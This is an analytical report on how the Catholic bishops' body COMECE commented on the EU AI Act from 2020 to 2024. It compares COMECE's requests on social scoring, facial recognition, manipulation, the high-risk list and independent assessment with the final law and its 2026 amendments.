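# COMECE's positions on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

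## Who COMECE is and how it took part in the making of the AI Act

The Commission of the Bishops' Conferences of the European Union (COMECE) represents the Catholic bishops of the EU's member states to the EU institutions. Between 2020 and 2024 it commented several times, mostly in short texts, on the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) and the plans that led to it. The Act, an EU regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose, was proposed by the European Commission in April 2021 and came into force on 1 August 2024. COMECE had no vote on the law, but it had a treaty right to dialogue with the institutions and a small staff in Brussels, and it regularly wrote to whichever government was chairing the Council of the EU.

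### The bishops' commission and Article 17

COMECE dates from 1980. The bishops' conferences of the EU each delegate a bishop to it. Its secretariat follows legislation, answers consultations and drafts papers on subjects from migration to farming, and AI is a small part of that work.

COMECE writes on many subjects jointly with the Conference of European Churches (CEC), a body of mainly Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches. The two put their combined membership at around 380 million people. A joint paper commits both organisations, and readers usually cannot tell which one wanted a given sentence.

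The legal basis for COMECE's dialogue with the EU is Article 17 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its third paragraph obliges the Union to maintain an "open, transparent and regular dialogue" with churches. COMECE's *Annual Report 2022* stresses that this dialogue is an obligation for the EU, not an option. But the Commission proposes laws, Parliament and the Council amend and pass them, and Article 17 gives churches no seat in those negotiations and no guarantee that anyone will act on their requests. In 2022 the churches were unhappy with the dialogue. They wanted meetings that went beyond symbolism, and they objected to a high-level meeting that January at which the Commission had brought religious leaders and non-confessional organisations together.

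The most regular product of the dialogue is the Presidency contribution. A different member state chairs the Council every six months, and COMECE and CEC often send the incoming government a paper of recommendations across all its priorities. They were still doing so for the Irish Presidency, when COMECE and CEC (2026) called the exchange a "consolidated and fruitful practice". Three of the papers that matter for AI are Presidency contributions, and they treat AI briefly largely because they also had to cover vaccines, asylum and the climate.

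Friederike Ladenburger, COMECE's adviser on ethics, research and health, is the staff member named most often in connection with its AI work. She filed COMECE's 2020 submission to the European Commission and was secretary of its Working Group on Ethics, a panel of experts from the national bishops' conferences moderated by the Maltese theologian Emmanuel Agius. The group's only meeting in 2022 was about assisted suicide. Alessandro Calcagno was secretary of the Legal Affairs Commission, which dealt with data protection and children's online safety. Both subjects are related to AI, but COMECE placed the AI Act in its ethics chapter rather than among its legal files. This may partly explain why its papers so seldom propose wording for specific articles.

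By January 2024 the working group had become the Commission on Ethics, with the Slovenian bishop Anton Jamnik as president. Its field also seems to have widened. An older version of COMECE's policy page, *Ethics, Research & Health*, describes the field as chiefly bioethics, and the current version adds new technologies.

### The Act and its timetable

The Commission began with a White Paper, a discussion document, in February 2020 and took comments on it until 14 June. It published the proposal for the Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and the Council then worked out their positions separately. National ministers agreed the Council's position on 6 December 2022, as the Council of the EU announced in *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), and Parliament voted on its own on 14 June 2023. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text behind closed doors, in talks known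 as a trilogue, and reached a provisional deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models that August. A 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules.

The Act has four tiers of risk. Article 5 prohibits the practices in the top tier, such as social scoring, where people are rated by their behaviour or character and then treated badly without justification or in unrelated contexts. The second tier covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies may sell these systems only if they meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. The third tier requires transparency. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a chatbot, and those who publish deepfakes must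 disclose it. The fourth tier covers everything else, which is most AI software, and adds almost no new duties. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The legislators added these rules to the 2021 proposal during the negotiations.

Seven countries held the Council Presidency between the proposal and the final vote: Portugal, Slovenia, France, the Czech Republic, Sweden, Spain and Belgium. The churches' contributions to these Presidencies are therefore a fair way to judge how consistently they raised AI.

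### What COMECE wrote, and when

COMECE's most detailed paper on AI regulation, its *Annex to the public consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), predates the proposal for the AI Act. Ladenburger submitted it to the Commission on 13 June 2020, a day before the deadline. COMECE had already answered a Parliament consultation on robotics in 2017 and published *Robotisation of Life* in 2019. COMECE wrote the annex alone, and all of it concerns AI. It covers how to define the term, how to sort uses by risk, who should pay for damage, how to protect children and personal data, and what to do about weapons and cyber-attacks.

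In one passage about the Church's own affairs, COMECE worried that AI tools used against money laundering could bring "undue interference in the organisation of Churches and charitable organisations". This mixture of moral argument and institutional interest is usual for COMECE, whose legal work includes checking how EU proposals would affect the daily life of the Church.

In its 2020 text, COMECE favoured an EU regulation, which applies directly in every member state, so that national rules would not diverge. Seven months later, in January 2021, COMECE and CEC (2021) repeated this point to the Portuguese Presidency in almost the same words, along with the lines that followed it on legal certainty and predictability. At least part of the churches' joint position on AI therefore began as a Catholic draft. The joint contribution has only a few paragraphs on AI, within a section on digital policy,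 in which the churches backed compulsory rules limited to high-risk uses. The Commission did choose a regulation, but it had already been leaning that way, and COMECE presented its view as agreement with the Commission.

Once the proposal was out, the churches' comments became much shorter. The first came in COMECE and CEC's joint contribution to the Slovenian Presidency, which ran for the second half of 2021. The paper is undated, but it refers to recovery payments due between July and September as still to come, which suggests it was written that summer. It gives the AI Act two sentences and one recommendation. COMECE and CEC welcomed the proposal's general approach, thought its ethical references were weak, and asked for more analysis of remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces).

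The Commission also invited public feedback on the proposal that summer, until early August. It is unclear whether COMECE responded. Neither the Slovenian contribution nor the later French one mentions a submission in its discussion of AI.

The French contribution, from January 2022, is a little fuller. In it, COMECE and CEC (2022) gave the Act part of one page and made three recommendations, on social scoring, real-time biometric systems and how to divide responsibility between the companies in an AI supply chain. A delegation took the paper to the French ambassador to the EU on 7 March. Russia had invaded Ukraine eleven days earlier, and the churches also used the meeting to press for humanitarian corridors and the reception of refugees. COMECE later wrote that the war and the lessons of the pandemic had dominated its ethics and health work that year.

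Even so, COMECE says that it followed the Act through the Council and Parliament in 2022. The evidence is a single paragraph in its annual report, listing four demands about the Act's scope and its high-risk rules. COMECE wrote the paragraph in its own name only, for general readers rather than a named institution. It said that it "suggested" these points during the negotiations, but did not say to whom or in what form. The chapter lists four contributions for the year, three on abortion and one on energy. If COMECE made a written submission on the AI Act, it did not list it there. The report includes a photograph taken in February 2023, so the public could read the demands in it only after the Council had fixed its position.

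The Czech Presidency brought the Council to that position, but COMECE's accounts of two meetings with Czech representatives don't mention AI. COMECE and CEC met the Czech ambassador on 24 October 2022, six weeks before ministers agreed, and Ladenburger was in the delegation. According to COMECE's press release *Czech EU Presidency* (2022), they discussed Ukraine, energy prices and the rule of law, and the delegation handed over a joint contribution titled "Europe as a task: rethink, rebuild, repower". It is unknown whether the contribution mentioned AI. A second delegation met the Czech prime minister, Petr Fiala, in Prague on 7 December, the day after the Council adopted its position.

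Little evidence has been found of COMECE's work on the Act in 2023. CEC and COMECE's February paper, *Programme of the Swedish Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2023), covers the war, energy, migration and foreign aid but not AI, although Parliament would vote on the Act during that Presidency. There is no known contribution to the Spanish Presidency, which led the trilogue for the Council, and no known public comment by COMECE on Parliament's vote or the trilogue. Other lobbies did comment publicly. The technology industry's association, DIGITALEUROPE, published *A text we can work with* (2023) on the day of the vote.

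Public silence is weak evidence about private contacts, particularly for a trilogue. The Presidency's preparatory note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is marked "LIMITE", which restricts its circulation. COMECE's staff could have spoken to officials without leaving any trace. An account of such work would most likely appear in its annual reports. COMECE published one for 2021, and its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) has chapters on ethics and on the Article 17 dialogue.

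The Belgian Presidency oversaw the final votes on the AI Act. In January 2024, CEC and COMECE published a joint paper for the Presidency, *Programme of the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union* (2024). The paper does not mention AI, and the closest it comes is a warning about too much digital technology in schools.

That same month, however, COMECE produced its only complete statement on the Act. COMECE's *A European Call for Responsibility* (2024), dated 27 January and signed by Jamnik, runs to about two and a half pages and is entirely about AI. The Commission on Ethics wrote it without CEC and addressed it to no single institution. The statement welcomed the deal and listed ethical principles for carrying out the law. In its press release of 2 February, COMECE (2024) referred to the Act's "recent adoption", which was premature. The member states' ambassadors endorsed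 the text that day, but Parliament did not vote until March. The negotiators had settled the substance seven weeks before Jamnik signed, so the statement could hardly change the articles, though it might still influence how the EU applied the Act and what laws came next.

### The complaint about churches as stakeholders

In the White Paper, the Commission had promised "maximum stakeholders participation" in the governance of AI and named consumer organisations, social partners, businesses, researchers and civil society. In its 2020 submission, COMECE noted "with disappointment the absence of references to Churches", argued that their specific status under Article 17 called for an explicit mention, and offered to take part. COMECE doubted that the EU needed a new agency for AI at all, but wanted churches mentioned if the EU did create some coordinating body.

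Article 67 of the AI Act creates an advisory forum for stakeholders. The forum gives technical expertise and advice to the Commission and to the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission chooses the forum's members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI. The article lists industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized companies, civil society and academia, but does not mention churches. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent seats, as do three European standards organisations.

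The final text does not grant this request. A church body with the right expertise could presumably get a seat as civil society, but that would not address COMECE's argument that the treaty puts churches in a category of their own.

The Article 17 dialogue continues separately from the forum, and by 2026 it included AI. That June, COMECE (2026) took part in a seminar at the European Parliament on AI, health and isolation, where Agius spoke. CEC (2026) contributed to a European Commission seminar on the ethical and social impact of AI.

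## Social scoring, biometric surveillance and the manipulation of vulnerable people

Article 5 of the Commission's 2021 proposal banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The adopted Act has eight bans, and a company that breaks one risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. No known COMECE paper discusses the bans one by one. COMECE took positions on social scoring and biometrics in joint papers with CEC, in about a sentence each time. Its only remarks on manipulation date from 2020, before there was a draft law.

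### Social scoring

The proposed ban applied only to scoring "by public authorities or on their behalf". It would have prevented a city government from rating its residents' trustworthiness and then refusing them a service on unrelated grounds, but would not have stopped a private company from doing much the same.

In January 2022, COMECE and CEC asked the French Presidency for a ban on social scoring that would cover "private entities" as well as public authorities. They gave no reasons and named no specific practice or industry.

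The Council had already drafted this change. In a progress report of 22 November 2021, the Slovenian Presidency told member states that its compromise text, prepared after 18 governments sent written comments, extended the ban to private actors. The churches were therefore backing an amendment about two months old, and their own paper to the Slovenian Presidency had not mentioned social scoring. The Council kept the change in its common position of December 2022, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Parliament's negotiators had the same extension in their draft by February 2023, as European Business Review reported. With both institutions in favour, the change was fairly safe before the trilogue began.

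Article 5(1)(c) of the final Act does not specify a type of actor, so it applies to everyone. Recital 31, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, confirms this by referring to scoring "by public or private actors". The Act therefore fully meets the churches' request on this point.

The ban still covers scoring only when the score leads to bad treatment that either takes place in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A bank may therefore rate loan applicants on their repayment record, subject to the high-risk rules, but the ban could apply if it marked them down for the people they associate with online. The churches did not comment on these conditions, which were in the original proposal.

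### Live facial recognition

COMECE's position on biometrics is harder to pin down, because it seems to change direction between 2020 and 2022.

The Commission's 2020 consultation form asked whether remote biometric identification in public spaces needed more rules, with answers ranging from no further rules to a complete ban. The published copy of COMECE's form does not show which box it ticked. In the comment field, COMECE supported "a focus on the strict application of GDPR standards", meaning the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and welcomed further discussion. It thought EU guidance would be useful if it stressed proportionality, necessity and limits based on purpose. Elsewhere in the submission, it called AI technologies potentially "aggressive" in collecting data and found it hard to justify requests for flexibility in applying the GDPR to them. COMECE's position was cautious,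 and it did not call for a general ban in its comments. Relying on the GDPR also leaves a gap, because the regulation does not govern police work, which comes under a separate directive. COMECE quoted a paper by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency on police facial recognition, but only for the point that new technologies require consultation with experts and everyone affected.

COMECE also argued that profiling on the basis of faith affects any believer, whether of a majority or a minority religion. Article 5(1)(g) of the final Act fits this concern. It forbids systems that use biometric data to infer people's religious beliefs, among other sensitive traits, whether their religion is large or small. COMECE had not asked for such a ban, and the 2021 proposal did not contain one.

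In the summer of 2021, COMECE and CEC went a little further. Remote biometric identification needed "a deep analysis", they wrote, "especially in situations and conditions where the use should be prohibited". This implies that the law should prohibit some uses, but the churches did not say which, and they left the point out of their list of recommendations. The EU's data protection authorities had been much more definite in a joint opinion that June, calling for a general ban on recognising people automatically in public spaces.

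In their January 2022 paper, COMECE and CEC wrote that the option of real-time biometric identification "must be extended" to actors who are not law enforcement authorities but are "collaborating with them". Read literally, this means the churches wanted more organisations to be able to use live facial recognition.

This could be a drafting error. The recommendation just before it asks for a wider ban on social scoring, and the drafter could easily have meant to ask for a wider ban here too. A request for more biometric recognition is also hard to reconcile with the churches' request for prohibitions six months earlier, and with their welcoming the "raised concerns" about the technology a few lines above.

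But the French version, COMECE and CEC's *Contribution de la COMECE et de la CEC* (2022), has the same meaning ("doit être étendue"), so this is not a mistake in one translation. The Council papers of the time also support the literal reading. All three of the churches' recommendations on the AI Act closely resemble passages in the Slovenian progress report, and they come in the same order:

| Subject | Council of the EU, November 2021 | COMECE and CEC, January 2022 |
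|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Extends the ban "also to private actors" | Extend the ban "to private entities" |
| Real-time biometrics | Allows use by "other actors, acting on behalf of law enforcement authorities" | Extend use to actors "collaborating with them" |
| Supply chains | Re-evaluate roles to "better reflect the reality of designing an AI system" | Re-evaluate roles to "better reflect the reality of AI value chains" |
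| Other laws | Avoid "conflicting obligations" under data protection and policing law | Avoid "conflicting legislation" on privacy and law enforcement |

The progress report was marked restricted, but its contents were public within a week. Statewatch's *Council aims to simplify use of mass biometric surveillance by law enforcement* quoted the biometrics passage at length on 29 November. A week later, Malgieri and Tiani (2021) discussed the compromise text in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* and found "lights and shadows" in it.

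Most likely, somebody turned a summary of the Council's changes into a list of recommendations, and either agreed with the biometrics change or did not notice that it loosened the rules. This is a guess, because no document shows what the drafters were working from. If it is right, the sentence is weak evidence that either church body had thought about the matter and wanted more facial recognition. They still made the request in writing, in two languages, and no correction is known.

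The two readings also differ less in law than in plain English. The Presidency's compromise text, which the Council of the EU circulated on 29 November, put the words "or on their behalf" into the ban itself, so both the ban and its exceptions would cover a security company working for the police. The Presidency's summary mentioned only the permission. The final Act takes the same approach as the compromise text, by defining law enforcement to include activities carried out on behalf of the authorities. It therefore widens both the permission and the restriction to some extent, whichever the churches wanted. But "collaborating" is a looser term than "on their behalf". A supermarket that runs live facial recognition for its own purposes and passes some matches to the police is probably outside this ban, and would instead be subject to data protection law and the high-risk rules.

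### The exceptions for the police

JD Supra's *EU AI Act Agreed* describes a compromise with Parliament, which had wanted a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits its real-time use for law enforcement unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a real and present or foreseeable threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to locate or identify a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

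The exception for suspects is narrower than in the 2021 proposal, which referred to a list of 32 offences and a three-year threshold. The Slovenian text had widened the second purpose by adding threats to health and to critical infrastructure, but the negotiators removed both.

A member state must also pass a national law before its police can use such systems, and it may allow less than Article 5 does, or nothing. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They may use it only to confirm the identity of a particular person they are looking for, within limits of time and place. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may begin without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the data. According to Biometric Update's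 *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, the Commission's guidelines on the bans rule out live facial recognition to identify a shoplifter, as well as broad, untargeted scanning.

These rules include all three of COMECE's 2020 principles in some form: use must be strictly necessary, safeguards must be proportionate, and the police may look only for a specific person for a specific purpose. The overlap is not surprising, because the Commission had written much of this into its first draft, and necessity and proportionality are standard tests in EU law.

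Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the three exceptions as narrow. Digital rights groups disagree. Common Dreams reported that Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, complained that the EU had "taken steps to legalize live public facial recognition across the bloc". Her complaint is partly about what the law signals to governments, because Article 5 does not itself give any police force permission to use the technology. A government that wants live facial recognition now has an EU text to copy from, and EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* advises campaigners to press for stricter national rules.

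Another objection is that the ban covers only identification without significant delay. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* calls the distinction between immediate and later identification arbitrary, because police could identify people at a protest from recordings under much looser conditions, even without suspicion of a crime. The example is somewhat overstated, since Article 26 of the Act requires a link to an offence, a criminal case, a real threat of an offence or a missing person. But the objection still holds, because someone whom the police identify the next morning has lost about as much privacy as someone they identify on the spot.

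Lawyers have found weaknesses in the procedure too. An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that criminal law differs between member states, so the same use could be legal in one country and banned in another. It also objects that Article 5(2) lists factors to weigh, such as the consequences for people's rights, without specifying who should weigh them, how or when. Article 5(3) gives that task to the authority that approves the request, which partly answers the objection. Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* reports the legal scholar Douwe Korff's complaint that police must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities when they use a system, but not when they request approval, so these regulators may find out late.

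COMECE is not known to have joined any of this criticism.

### Manipulation, children and care robots

Article 5(1)(a) and (b) cover AI that distorts people's behaviour. No COMECE comment on either clause is known from 2021 to 2024. The joint papers of 2021 and 2022 do not mention manipulation in their passages on AI, and it is not among the four demands in COMECE's 2022 annual report. The churches did raise the protection of children, but in connection with the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. In January 2022 COMECE and CEC asked for specific clauses on children in the articles of that act, but made no such request about the AI Act in the same document.

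COMECE had said more in its 2020 submission, where it called the child "the most vulnerable actor" in the use of AI and asked for "strong clauses" on children in any comprehensive AI law. It suggested as a model the EU's audiovisual rules, which protect the physical, mental and moral development of minors. It also asked for dialogue with parents and family associations, and praised earlier Commission work on internet-connected toys. The Commission had raised the idea of requiring producers of humanoid robots to consider the immaterial harm their products could do, for instance to elderly people in care. COMECE wanted any such clause to cover children as well.

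Care robots were among the applications that worried COMECE most. It wrote that their use in nursing homes must be "visible, predictable and terminable" for each person under a robot's supervision, that human oversight was essential, and that "the danger of deception has to be reduced". It also noted that a care robot may depend on processing personal data, but a person with advanced dementia cannot validly consent to this. COMECE suggested clarifying the law on living wills so that people could decide about consent in advance.

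The final Act addresses these concerns only in part. Article 5(1)(a) bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, subject to the same condition of actual or reasonably likely significant harm.

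Both clauses changed considerably after 2021. The proposal covered only systems deployed "in order to" distort behaviour. The Council of the EU's Slovenian text added systems that have this effect regardless of intent, and the final Act keeps the addition. The same text added people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The proposal required physical or psychological harm of any degree, while the final text requires "significant" harm, which can also be financial.

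A talking toy that urged a child to try dangerous dares would clearly be banned under Article 5(1)(b). The 2024 version of Article 5 never names children, but covers them under "age", along with the elderly. The audiovisual model that COMECE suggested is also broader than this ban, because it concerns a child's development, including moral development. An app that made a child a little more dependent and lonelier each month might do real damage without anyone being able to prove significant harm.

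Care robots show the same difficulty. Suppose a woman with dementia comes to believe that the machine at her bedside is a nurse who is fond of her. COMECE would presumably call this deception, but Article 5 bans it only if it distorts her behaviour and is reasonably likely to do her significant harm. The Act's transparency rules require providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but a notice may not mean much to someone who soon forgets it. Article 5 does not entitle her to have the robot switched off. The preamble exempts lawful medical treatment from the manipulation bans and mentions the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives. The Act has no rule on living wills, which are mostly a matter for national law.

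### The 2026 ban on "nudifier" apps

In 2026 the EU added two bans to Article 5 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. One covers AI systems that create or alter realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent, such as "nudifier" apps that undress someone in a photograph. The other covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. The earlier bans did not fit these systems well, because a nudifier app does not need to distort anyone's behaviour.

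The Commission had not proposed either ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced them in its negotiating mandate of March 2026, while Parliament proposed an equivalent ban on non-consensual intimate content. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 and gives 2 December 2026 as the date both bans start to apply.

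Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the ban on intimate material as covering images, video, audio and similar content. Marketing a system as a general image tool does not exempt it, because the bans also cover systems that can reasonably be expected to produce such output, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law covers users who make false intimate images of real people as well as developers, Euronews (2026) reported. Editing an existing picture does not count as manipulation if it exposes no more of the body and does not change the nature of any sexual activity shown. The ban on child abuse material allows a "without right" defence under national law.

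COMECE welcomed the restrictions. In EWTN News' *Brussels bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps days before Pope Leo’s AI encyclical*, Friederike Ladenburger called them "legally justified" because the apps process biometric and intimate data in ways that undermine dignity, privacy, consent and the protection of minors. She also called the apps "a form of technological exploitation that objectifies the person". COMECE is not known to have requested this ban earlier. But the ban on child abuse material is the first in Article 5 to concern children specifically, and it comes closer to the "strong clauses" COMECE asked for in 2020 than any ban adopted in 2024.

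## High-risk systems: scope, the list and outside checks

Most of the AI that worried COMECE is legal in the EU. The bans in Article 5 do not cover a typical care robot or a program that helps a judge research a case, so how the AI Act regulates these systems depends mainly on whether they count as high-risk. If they do, the Act's requirements fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. COMECE took positions on which systems should face these requirements and on who should check compliance.

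### A German scale of harm

The Commission's 2020 White Paper proposed classing an AI application as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, and the particular use was also likely to cause them. A hospital's appointment software would meet only the first condition. COMECE objected to the sector condition because it did not believe that some sectors were inherently riskier than others. It wanted "a single case analysis" of every application, based on use.

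COMECE suggested four levels, for applications with some, significant, serious or "untenable" potential for harm. The scale comes from an opinion by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel that advised the German government. The original has a fifth level at the bottom for negligible harm, which would need no special measures, so COMECE lost little by leaving it out. COMECE wrote only that the consequences should range from approval in advance to a partial ban. The German panel was more specific:

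| Potential for harm | Data Ethics Commission's measures | Nearest equivalent in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Some | Inspections after launch, a published risk assessment, transparency duties | Transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| Regular or significant | Approval before launch | High-risk requirements, which most providers check themselves |
| Serious | A live interface for "always on" supervision | The same high-risk requirements |
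| Untenable | A complete or partial ban | The bans in Article 5 |

The Commission dropped its two-part test in the 2021 proposal, and the Act classifies systems mostly by use, as COMECE had wanted. But the Act has one high-risk tier, while the German scale has two, so a program that marks school exams must meet the same basic requirements as one that ranks emergency patients.

COMECE thought that analysing each case would give "full legal certainty". This seems doubtful, because a company can look up a list before it spends money on a product but can't be sure how an authority will judge its case. The Data Ethics Commission reduced this problem by recommending that the legislator write one set of criteria for all systems, such as how many people a system affects and whether anyone can reverse the effects. Article 7 of the Act contains similar criteria, but the European Commission applies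 them when it amends the list of high-risk uses, not each time a company launches a system.

### Private users

The first of COMECE's four demands in 2022 was "to extend the scope of the application to private users". COMECE thought it unfortunate that the draft Act regulated only professional uses of AI.

That description was too broad, because the draft did regulate companies that sell AI to consumers and left out only what consumers then do with it. The final Act takes the same approach, so COMECE did not get the change it sought. Article 3(4) excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a "deployer", the person or body that uses a system. Article 2(10), reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, also exempts private individuals from deployers' obligations.

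A nursing home that uses a high-risk robot must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee it and keep its logs. A man who uses the same robot to look after his mother at home has none of these duties. This exemption is reasonable because few families could run a compliance system, and enforcing one would mean inspecting people's homes. EU data protection law also exempts purely household activity.

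However, private use can harm other people, and the Act's preamble acknowledges that a system may affect "persons other than the deployer" (DATUREX, *Recital 13*, 2024). Even the 2026 ban on nudifier apps refers to "the deployer" in its rule on use. Read literally, the rule may not cover someone who makes an image with such an app for purely private purposes, although criminal law might. COMECE gave no example of the private uses it had in mind, so it is unclear whether it wanted consumers to have all the duties or only to obey a few prohibitions.

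### What the list leaves out

The second demand was about the list of high-risk systems. COMECE saw a danger that the list would be exhaustive, so that "all systems not listed are permitted without significant restrictions". COMECE and CEC had already welcomed concerns about the list in January 2022, but did not say whether they found it too long or too short.

The Act's list of high-risk systems is still closed. Annex III names specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Annex I separately covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. A system outside both annexes may still have to meet data protection, consumer and product safety law, and people must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot. But the provider of such a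 system has none of the Act's duties on risk management, data quality or human oversight, so COMECE's description is roughly correct.

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as the uses already listed, so adding a ninth area would need legislation. The Commission can also remove uses. The 2021 proposal already included the power to add uses, and COMECE did not mention it in its 2022 paragraph.

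In one respect the law moved away from COMECE's position. The 2021 proposal treated every use in Annex III as high-risk, but the final Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, the exemption can apply if a system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already done
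- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment.

A tool that converts job applications into a standard format could qualify for the exemption, but one that profiles applicants could not, because profiling always makes a listed system high-risk. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples. Its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) were open for comment until 23 July.

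COMECE's own list of worrying uses offers a way to test Annex III. In 2020 it named AI that influences democratic processes, AI in the administration of justice, border patrols by unmanned robots, and care robots. Annex III covers the first three at least in part:

- **Democratic processes:** It includes systems intended to influence an election or how people vote, but not tools that only help a campaign organise itself. A social media feed that affects votes without being intended to would probably fall outside.
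- **Justice:** It includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case.
- **Border robots:** It does not name them, but it does include systems that detect, recognise or identify people in border control, which a patrol robot would presumably need to do.

The entries on elections and on detecting people at borders were not in the 2021 proposal. Care robots are not on the list and can be high-risk only because of a particular function or under product law.

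### Decisions on life and death

COMECE's third demand was for the strictest regulation of "all decisions taken by AI systems on life and death". It gave no reason or examples. The phrase could cover emergency medicine, self-driving cars and weapons, which EU law treats very differently.

The Act has no separate category for such decisions. Article 14 requires providers to design every high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The article's strictest oversight rule covers remote biometric identification, where at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no two-person rule for systems that help decide which patient a doctor sees first.

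The rules for medicine come closest to what COMECE wanted. The 2021 proposal listed systems for dispatching ambulances and fire engines, and the final Annex III adds the triage of emergency patients. The EU's 2017 medical device rules go further. They put software that informs diagnosis or treatment in the highest risk class if the resulting decisions could cause death or irreversible harm to health, and companies cannot approve devices in that class themselves. So EU law already singled out some life-and-death software before COMECE made its demand.

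Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, which are listed in Section B of Annex I, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The EU is meant to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it updates those laws.

The Act does not cover weapons. Article 2(3) excludes systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public or private body uses them. Verfassungsblog reports that the negotiators settled this exclusion in the last stages of the trilogue. The preamble explains that public international law is the better framework for military AI (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 24*). Because the exclusion applies only to systems "exclusively" for these purposes, image-recognition software sold to both an army and a border agency would come under the Act for its civilian use.

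In 2020, COMECE asked the EU to ban fully autonomous armed systems that lack human supervision of their "critical functions". It also wanted the EU to work towards talks on a binding international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. COMECE knew that the White Paper did not cover military AI, and its preference for a treaty fits the reasoning in the preamble. The 2022 demand does not mention weapons. The military exclusion therefore should not count as a clear defeat for COMECE, though the AI Act did nothing to bring about the ban.

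### Who checks the system

In its fourth and most concrete demand, COMECE wrote that AI systems needed a high level of trustworthiness, which required an evaluation in advance "by independent third parties". It had held this view since at least 2020, when it wanted an outside assessment of high-risk services both before and after launch. It also thought a voluntary label for other AI would be useful only if an outside body certified it.

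The Act mostly relies on providers to check their own systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, they do so in seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The provider compares its documentation and quality management with the requirements, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the system. For biometrics, a provider that has not fully applied official standards needs a check by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by national authorities for this work. For AI in products, the check follows the law on the product concerned. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, according to activeMind.legal, but in 2026 biometrics was still the only area in Annex III with a role for notified bodies.

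Industry groups have generally favoured self-assessment. Developers update software often, and waiting for an auditor could delay improvements and add costs that small companies can least afford. Developers may also understand their systems better than an auditor would. The Act's preamble adds that it made sense to limit the role of professional certifiers at first because they had little experience with AI outside product safety.

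There was in fact a shortage of assessors. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, attributes part of the trouble in applying the Act to delays in setting up national assessment systems. It lets some existing product-safety bodies assess high-risk AI for 18 months, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

But a shortage is a reason to introduce outside checks gradually, not to leave them out indefinitely. A company that examines its own product has a financial interest in the result. This is a bigger problem in several of the areas where the Act allows self-assessment, because the people harmed may not notice the error. A nursing home will notice if a robot drops someone, but a job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly ranks 200th may never find out. Authorities can investigate after launch, but they depend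 partly on complaints from people who know something went wrong. This is probably the best argument for COMECE's demand, though COMECE did not make it.

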